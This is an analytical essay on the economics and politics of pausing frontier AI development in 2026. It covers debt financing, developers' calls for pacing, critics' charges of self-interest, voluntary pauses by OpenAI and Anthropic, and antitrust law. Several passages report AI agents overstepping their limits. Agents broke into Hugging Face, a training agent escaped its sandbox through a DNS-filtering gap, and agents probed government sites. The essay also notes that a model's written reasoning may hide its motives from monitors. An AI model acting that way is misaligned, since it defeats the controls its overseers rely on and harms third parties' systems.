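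Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra 10 a month for the six months before a rival releases something better. If the developer delays the release by two months and the rival does not, the model leads for only four months and earns 40 instead of 60. The developer has already paid for the training, so it loses the whole 20.

If every frontier developer waits two months, the new model still leads for six months and still earns 60, only later. Its developer pays for idle chips and staff in the meantime, but whichever company has the best existing model keeps its lead for two extra months. On these assumptions, a shared delay could cost very little and might even be profitable. Ball's strong argument against holding back a single company therefore applies with much less force to a delay that covers every company.

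However, it matters who "all" includes. Schneier and Sanders point out that open-source and Chinese developers trail the leaders by only a few months and give their models away. Under a cap on new data centres, those developers could use the chips they have to catch up with a frontier that had stopped moving. The leaders would then have little advantage left to charge extra for. A shared delay of two months would lengthen the period in which a model pays for itself, but a pause of two years might end that period for everyone. Continuations assumes that revenue would catch up with capability during a slowdown and does not discuss how competition would affect prices.

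Ball's second point applies more to lenders. The companies building data centres expect to sell AI services to nearly the whole world, and nobody spends $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred approved customers. Limits on releasing or using models would be much worse for anyone who had paid for the data centres than a halt to training, because a halt would leave existing models on sale everywhere.

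### Who would lose

When a developer saves money by not building, its suppliers lose revenue. Epoch AI describes borrowing in which investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to buy a little more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic, and about $15.2 billion to construct the 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. That is up to $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, excluding the builders' own money. Chip makers and construction firms would lose sales of about that size for each gigawatt that a cap prevented, so the claim that a pause would benefit "every AI player" financially cannot hold for them.

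Investors in the suppliers know how exposed they are. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8 per cent that day, Oracle 6 per cent, Broadcom 5 per cent and Nvidia 3 per cent. The newsletter rightly cautions that this sequence does not prove a cause. The two revenue figures also differed because of how they were defined, not because sales had fallen. A treaty that stopped data-centre construction would be far worse news for these investors.

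Oracle depends especially heavily on OpenAI. The two companies have a five-year contract worth $300 billion, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire annualised revenue in September. Oracle said in November, after raising another $20 billion, that the contract was fully funded, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). The funding lets Oracle build the data centres, but Oracle gets its money back only if OpenAI pays.

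Lenders would take losses in a fixed order. In the chip deal, a company created for the purpose borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which profits from the sale of these chips, could take over the lease or have the chips sold. The proceeds would go first to the holders of $30 billion of senior debt, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall on that debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The holders of the remaining $4.5 billion have no such guarantee and would be repaid last, so they receive 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the senior debt.

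One event could hurt everyone in this chain. If a halt to training led developers to default, it would probably also reduce Broadcom's chip sales just as lenders called on its guarantee. The chips would be worth less too, because other developers would be trying to sell theirs.

A cap on new data centres might make chips already in use more valuable, because existing capacity would be scarce and its owners could charge more for it. Lenders to finished sites would then be safer than before, but lenders to half-built sites could lose heavily unless the treaty exempted those sites. Exempting them would reduce both the savings and the delay. The Continuations post covers additional data centres but does not say whether half-built ones count as additional.

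Shareholders in the developers have the most to lose on paper, and a rough calculation suggests that the savings from a pause would do little to compensate them. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's research compute costs about $19 billion a year. Saving all of it for two years would come to $39 billion, less than 3 per cent of the $1.4 trillion valuation the company hopes for. Spending would have risen without a pause, so the real saving could be larger, but even three times as much would be about 8 per cent. Investors would be worse off if the pause reduced what they expected to earn from future models by more than it saved.

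Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The Continuations cap is meant to delay recursive self-improvement. Investors who buy shares at a $1.4 trillion valuation would be paying largely for the progress the treaty would delay, so they would be unlikely to welcome it just because this year's computing bill had fallen.

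Many employees are also shareholders. In a comment on an older forum post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a reader argues that staff paid partly in ownership of future profits would lose much of that pay if their company stopped work on capabilities, so developers should pay mainly in money that keeps its value. Another reader suggests buying shares back from employees. The post itself focuses on the risk that if one developer pauses, its best researchers may leave for rivals that have not, and take their knowledge with them. To keep them, it suggests early warning, other projects and even years of paid leave. A pause shared by all frontier developers would leave researchers fewer places to go, but it would not restore the value of their shares.

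### A correction now or later

Continuations accepts that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall. It argues that a managed fall now is better than an unmanaged one later, after a credit bubble has grown large enough to endanger the whole financial system.

This is hard to reconcile with his claim that every AI company would gain. If investors believed that claim, the developers' shares should rise on news of a treaty. He could reply that the fall would come from the suppliers' shares, or that share prices rest on hopes that would be disappointed with or without a pause. His talk of a bubble suggests the second reply. On that view, a pause would destroy little wealth, since it would only reveal sooner that the wealth was never there. The shareholders' losses would then result from a bad investment, but they would still blame the treaty.

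His worry about debt has some basis. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of borrowing for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders agreed to much of this before the company's sales took off, so they were relying on future growth. So far that growth has come, with annualised revenue above $47 billion by May 2026. But debts that depend on growth are also a reason not to impose a pause suddenly, since a treaty could stop the growth.

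The market might fall even without a pause. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was sliding into a correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10 per cent from a peak. A fair estimate of the cost of a pause would leave out losses that would have happened anyway, but nobody knows how large those losses would be.

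The case for acting early is stronger for loans than for shares. Lenders release the money for Anthropic's chips in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by summer 2027. A halt before then would come when less had been borrowed. Epoch AI finds lenders willing to finance even larger projects, so waiting for them to pull back is probably not an alternative. Ferguson thought the limits of the capital markets might slow the race, but so far they have not.

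Commitments are growing quickly too. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart. Each new contract a developer cannot cancel moves it from the first row of the payoff table towards the third, where it gains little by pausing with its rivals and a lot by cheating. Hughes could offer to scrap fifteen unfinished ships because his own government was paying for them. A similar offer on data centres would need the consent of suppliers and lenders, or a law that overrode their contracts, and somebody would have to decide whether to compensate them.

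## The developers' calls to slow down and the charge of self-interest

Between June and November 2026 the leading American developers repeatedly called for AI development to slow down. Unlike Hughes, who had offered to give up particular ships, none of them offered to give up a particular model or data centre, but their requests did become more specific. In June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and by November its chief executive wanted a law that would make developers wait before using new models to build better ones. Critics replied that the companies were acting in their own interest.

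### What each call asked for

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. They reported that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software, and warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. They thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but didn't ask anyone to use it yet.

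Anthropic also wrote in the post that if developers had a reliable way to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A real pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggered the pause, what ended it and who decided. One company could stop alone immediately, but in Favaro and Clark's view that would mostly change who was in front.

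On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The petition did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

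The signatories also disagreed with one another, as their comments in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of the AI developer Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. Readers can therefore infer very little from a signature about which limits the signer would accept.

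Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the next day that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". He said this was in everyone's interest and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He was more tentative on a podcast, saying developers "may have to pace" their work to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities. He did not propose a rate, a threshold or a date in either statement.

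### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the petition and in September went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

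He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

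His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November. In it he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes developers can build it safely. He proposed legislation based on five principles:

1. Risk assessment: a developer would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
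2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to give them roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit: for perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing the frontier: safety and security would have to keep up with capability.

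He prefers to enforce pacing by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. The government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its sale.

Anthropic has adopted the wait but set it at 14 days, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the gap reflects pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

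The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policies for it, estimated how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and come from the group's own model, so they are best read as rough indications of scale.

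Lifland welcomes the waiting period and supports the first three principles, but he thinks the essay's main assumption is wrong. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland expects that to take many years of slowdown, and therefore an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume slowly if negotiations failed. He prefers a cap on the compute that developers use for AI research to Amodei's capability thresholds.

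### What the critics allege

Much of the suspicion comes from the timing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares only days before the June post, and that investors had recently valued it at close to $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) also noted that the company was urging a pause as it prepared to go public. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies called for a slowdown, released flagship models and filed for share offerings within one fortnight in June. Dave Karpf, who studies the political writing of technology executives, judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

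The dates are right, but a company that spends half a year preparing an offering will make most of its statements close to that offering. The second essay came out after Anthropic's shares had started trading, too late to raise the price at which the company sold them. The shares did rise about 8 per cent that day, to $98.85, which implies a previous close of around $91.50. They had dipped below the $83 offering price a week earlier, so more than half of the recovery came before the essay.

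Other critics see the calls as publicity. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the June post was "a genuine call to slow down" and said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He thought the figures on AI-written code showed a helpful tool, not a great leap. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated what its systems can do.

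The June post included a survey from March, in which the median researcher at Anthropic estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Favaro and Clark conceded that the true gain was probably lower. Outside evidence came in November, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This figure measures the progress of models rather than the output of people, but a near doubling is far too large to dismiss as hype.

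Karpf mainly objects that Amodei's plan consists of "proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because the government would require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does. He also expects the embedded evaluators to be weak, because if they earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed, and cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Karpf says bank supervisors can do their job because the law requires banks to admit them.

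That is a good criticism of evaluators whom a company invites in. But Amodei had asked governments to require outside evaluators at other companies, and his second essay includes them in a proposed law. Karpf also faults him for trusting the industry to regulate itself, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that he wants the government to make Anthropic's practices compulsory. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition.

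Anthropic may also want its own rules adopted before someone else writes harsher ones. In *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, Bonifacic (2026) finds that the company's share-offering documents show worry about how it will be regulated.

The suspicion that developers want relief from their spending rests mostly on their finances. Scherer (2026) points out in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* that Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion. He uses the figure to warn investors and workers that they may end up paying, not to explain the calls to slow down. Still, a company with commitments that large has an obvious reason to want its rivals to stop bidding for compute.

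Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that no government yet required. Dean Ball, by then its head of strategic futures, said he wanted the company to have a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, which doesn't address Bores' complaint about audits.

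His example counts against OpenAI but not Anthropic, whose chief executive has since asked for mandatory audits. Looking for one motive behind all the calls would be a mistake.

### The critics' own interests

The White House science adviser told the developers that they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026). That answer is useful to an administration that has mostly resisted binding rules, but it ignores the developers' argument that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone else.

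Nvidia has more money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei all year over China and open-source AI, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports, which would cost Nvidia sales and hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

Most of the other critics have positions to defend but no large financial stake in the outcome. Scherer co-wrote a report on what to do when the AI bubble bursts, and Lifland's group has its own slowdown plan. Well before Anthropic raised the idea of a global pause, the Internet Governance Project (IGP) had published research calling one unworkable. It argued that every major government and firm would have to take part, that each would have a strong incentive to defect, and that enforcement would require surveillance of computing worldwide. IGP also asked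 whether Anthropic was sincere about wanting outside views and said it looked forward to an invitation.

Some of the mistrust comes from the word "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what it means in practice, so opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that would never appear. A company can endorse pacing and later oppose every particular version of it, so outsiders can't tell much about what the company wants until there are detailed terms for it to accept or reject.

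### Which terms would suit which motive

A company acting mainly out of self-interest would ask for different terms depending on what it hoped to gain. The table compares those terms with what the developers have proposed.

| Motive | Terms that would serve it | What the developers proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A higher share price | Dramatic warnings, no binding limit and no delay to sales | No limits in June or July; in November, a wait before research use and a government veto over sales |
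| Keeping out smaller rivals | Licences, expensive duties without exemptions, and a federal law that overrides the states | Duties on frontier developers, a government veto, and states free to go further |
| Relief from spending | A cap on construction or compute, and release from contracts | Capability thresholds, with no cap on construction |
| Publicity | Promises that are vague or depend on others | A conditional pledge in June and a general petition in July, then a specific waiting period |
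| Safety | Outside audits, and limits that bind even the company proposing them | Compulsory audits and evaluators, and a short voluntary wait |

Of the possible selfish motives, a wish to cut spending fits the developers' calls worst. A developer that wanted lower bills would ask for a limit on new data centres, ideally one that voided its contracts for unbuilt sites. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, and a company waiting for permission to use a model would still owe its suppliers. Anthropic may privately welcome anything that reduces demand for chips, but Amodei has not asked for the kind of limit that would reduce it most.

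The charge that developers want to keep out rivals fits better, though only in part. The five principles apply to frontier models and frontier developers, so most of them would affect a firm trying to reach the frontier but not a small firm that adapts existing models. If compliance cost $50 million a quarter, it would add 0.3 per cent to Anthropic's operating expenses, which were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, but 10 per cent to those of a challenger spending $500 million. A government veto over training also works much like a licence, which a company with experienced safety staff and past approvals would probably find easier to get.

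But a company that wanted protection would also want a single federal law to replace the states' rules, and a promise that obeying it would shield the company from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and writes that compliance "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points. These positions are the best evidence in Amodei's essay against the charge of regulatory capture, because Anthropic would gain from the opposite terms and many lawmakers would have been willing to discuss them.

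The June post would have best suited a company selling shares, because it described Anthropic's technology to investors as close to improving itself and limited nothing. The November proposals are less convenient, since a government able to block a release could wipe out a quarter's growth. As Amodei worded it, however, the 60-to-90-day wait would apply only to using a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic could still sell the model from the first day, including the months when the model earns the most. The wait would therefore cost much less revenue than a delayed release, and perhaps none if competitors had to wait too.

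Amodei says something close to this himself. His first essay recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His terms would spare Anthropic's revenue, but he presents this openly as a reason why companies might agree, so it does not reveal a hidden motive.

The 14-day wait is the hardest term to interpret. A sincere company that feared losing ground would adopt a short wait on its own and recommend a longer one for everybody, but so would a cynical company, because 14 days delays it very little and looks responsible. Anthropic could show which it is by naming the conditions under which it would move to 60 days, or by letting its evaluators decide. A bill that imposed the full wait would be a clearer test, because Anthropic would have to spend its money supporting the bill, opposing it or quietly weakening it.

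### What the public record can establish

The record shows what each company asked for, when, and what it stood to gain. A reader can also compare its public requests with its lobbying, as Bores did, though American disclosure forms list the bills that lobbyists worked on and usually not what the lobbyists asked for. This evidence can't establish what an executive believes. The shipbuilders' role at the 1927 Geneva conference stayed obscure until William Shearer sued them for his fee, and even then the witnesses disagreed about what the companies had wanted from him. Internal messages about the AI companies' calls to slow down may also come out in a lawsuit years from now.

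Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September from a presumably well-paid job because he believed that his employer and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives". His resignation makes it hard to believe the fear inside these companies is all marketing, though it is better evidence about Coxon's views than about those of the executives who stayed. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when something else forced it to act.

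Executives may also come to believe what suits them. Amodei holds that careful work can make the risks acceptable, and Mowshowitz observes that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes to lead the field and pull its competitors towards better safety practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". If careful work is not enough, leading the field only makes everyone go faster. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He may be wrong, but a belief that a trillion-dollar company depends on deserves more checking than others, even if the person who holds it is honest.

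### Why a motive settles so little

Any risk that self-improving AI could escape human control is the same whether or not the person warning about it owns shares in Anthropic. The case for a limit has to rest on evidence about the models, and the companies' interests are mainly a reason to get that evidence from someone else. The naval powers also had a financial interest in 1921, since they wanted to save money and scarcely hid it, but their treaty still took dozens of battleships out of service.

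A party may also have an interest in signing an agreement but not in keeping it. The two companies in the invented market of 100 both gained by pausing together, but either could earn more by racing while the other paused. The concern for profit that led them to agree would also tempt them to cheat. Interests also change, as they did in the 1930s, when many governments stopped seeing cuts in naval spending as a benefit.

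A sincere concern for safety would not guarantee compliance either. Amodei believes that Anthropic can improve the whole industry's behaviour, and that it does so more effectively as a leading developer. If Anthropic joined a pause and then suspected, without proof, that a less careful competitor was secretly training a new model, it could conclude that safety required it to resume training. The other members would then face the same breach as if Anthropic had acted for money, and they would need inspectors who could show whether its suspicion was true.

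## Companies that pause alone or by agreement with rivals

No frontier developer has yet joined a pause that its rivals could verify. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether to stop work unilaterally, and their decisions give some evidence of how strongly competition affects a company considering it.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development alone if it thought its models were unsafe. The promise was part of its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions a model needs as it becomes more capable. In early 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the promise, according to *The end of voluntary pauses*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

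Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the newsletter that the company had hoped its own commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this "hasn't materialized as of yet". He thought the world was better off with Anthropic at the frontier, where it could do safety research on the most capable models and argue for regulation. He argued that a company that stopped while its rivals carried on would lack "any real credibility" when it warned about the dangers.

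One reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate such policies, was that the old commitments had created pressure in internal risk assessments to understate what models could do. Presumably this was because an honest finding of danger might have obliged the company to stop. Any agreement in which the parties measure themselves can create this temptation, and navies faced it when they declared the weight of their own cruisers.

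Anthropic still promises to keep to the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. So the promise lapses in a close race, when the company would lose most by stopping and is most tempted to cut corners. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, accepts that Anthropic does little extra harm by releasing a model when a rival is about to release something equally dangerous. But he objects to the new policy's statements that Anthropic "cannot" commit alone to certain practices, and thinks "will not" would be more accurate.

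Anthropic's later conduct supports him. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first round of training, from November to January (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). No incident had forced the delay, and no rival had promised to match it. But Anthropic could easily afford it, because it had raised $81 billion from its share offering eleven days before the announcement.

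Kaplan's point about credibility is also open to doubt. A leading developer that gave up sales to pause development would be more believable than one that only warned, and its example might push governments and rivals to act. But it could probably do this only once, and if nobody followed, it would lose both its position and its influence.

### OpenAI's summer halt

OpenAI first stopped work in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely resume. On 18 August, OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards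 it for good results.

The two weeks seem to have ended by the time of the post. Altman had already told reporters in late July that the break-in had forced a pause in training, according to Axios. The halt covered research, so customers could still use the models already on sale. Smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead because OpenAI was using them to test its safeguards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model that the company thought might be dangerously good at hacking, also stayed on hold until staff could move that work to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

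OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its research systems better, test them by attacking them, and monitor more of its training. Under the new rules, automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

Some of this monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) points out that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that a model would learn to hide its intentions. Outsiders could not check that claim or the judgement that it was safe to resume.

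### The September halt

On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot on the live internet, although it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. It had found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

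OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to a company statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service that sells OpenAI's models to software developers kept running.

OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If only one run stopped on the 20th and the rest stopped on the 25th, the full halt lasted about six days.

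Before ending the pause, OpenAI required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and then to attack the system again to look for others. The company decided never to restart the run in which the agent had escaped, and to begin a new one with more alignment training. Frontier training now has no live internet access. OpenAI told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### Costs, and how rivals responded

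OpenAI said in August that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It has not published an amount for either. The one figure it gave is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity being monitored. OpenAI would keep needing that compute to work more safely even if it never paused again.

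The halts did not visibly hurt sales, since revenue comes from finished models. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter that contained almost all of both halts. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave Astra the company's highest rating for hacking ability and described the safeguards for its release. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier. Any competitive setback probably affected later models, where outsiders can't yet see it.

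Pausing may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. The usual worry is the opposite, that researchers will leave a company that pauses.

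No rival is known to have stopped because OpenAI did. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. Axios judged that both companies were taking precautions "but neither is stopping". Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. It did so after its own models had reached outside companies' systems during tests, so the changes are poor evidence that one company's pause leads to another's.

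In September Altman and his staff discussed a voluntary pause that OpenAI might coordinate with its rivals. Siddiqui says the companies might find it hard to agree. Two weeks after that discussion, OpenAI paused without its rivals.

### What a few weeks cannot test

A short pause costs a developer little because a model's lead over its rivals lasts for months. In the earlier example, a model earns an extra 10 a month for six months, or 60 in total, before a rival catches up. Releasing it two weeks late costs its developer about 5 of that 60, and six weeks late about 14. If the developer stopped alone for a year, it would lose all 60, and probably much of what its next model would have earned. A company that accepts a two-week delay may well refuse to stop alone for a year.

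Lenders and suppliers had little reason to react either. OpenAI kept paying for its computing capacity, and nobody had to ask whether it could meet years of contracts without new models to sell. A long pause would raise that question almost immediately.

OpenAI's halts also had fairly clear end points, because engineers can close a gap in a filter and test whether it stays closed. A long pause would presumably have to wait for evidence that a much more capable model was safe, and developers have not agreed on what evidence would be enough. During the September halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that nuclear operators make, "an aspirational north star".

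OpenAI's August halt also did not test anyone's compliance, because the company had no agreement to break. It chose what to stop, decided when to resume and reported on itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more positive. She thought the halt could guide later decisions, because pacing means giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, however long that takes.

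The halts do show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work for a while without collapsing. Companies also seem more likely to pause after an accident than in response to a petition. In 2023 Aguirre's institute asked every developer to pause for six months, and none did, though tens of thousands of people signed. OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 after its own agents had escaped its controls.

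### Why the shipyards could not have signed the treaty

The governments that signed the 1922 treaty were the shipyards' customers, so they were free to buy fewer battleships and to promise each other that they would. If Bethlehem, Newport News and New York Shipbuilding had agreed among themselves to build fewer, they would have risked prosecution under the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890. Frontier AI developers are suppliers, as the shipyards were, and would run a similar risk if they agreed among themselves to pause.

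*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, examines how US antitrust law applies to a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so a case under it requires an agreement. A company that stops by its own decision, even under public pressure, has not made one, so halts like OpenAI's raise little legal concern.

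Once there is an agreement, courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning regardless of the justification. A joint pause is, in form, a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and Felstead thinks a court could well call that a limit on output.

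He quotes the Supreme Court's observation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se. In that case, which concerned televised college football, the Court instead applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless rival teams cooperate. It still struck down the limit on broadcasts. AI developers would find it hard to get even the rule of reason applied on that ground, because they can make their products without agreeing to restrain one another.

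The financial argument for a pause weakens the companies' legal position. In the hypothetical market of 100, each company's profit rises from 10 to 40 when both hold back together, and competition law exists largely to stop rivals from raising their profits this way. The 1922 treaty saved money for taxpayers, who had been paying for the ships, whereas the savings from a private pause would go to shareholders while customers waited longer for better models and perhaps paid more for the old ones. A developer that told investors a joint pause would be profitable could expect that statement to be used against it in court.

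### Whether a safety purpose counts

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price for contracts, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument, calling it a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Sherman Act. In Felstead's reading, Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and a court would be unlikely to hear an argument that one industry is too dangerous for competition.

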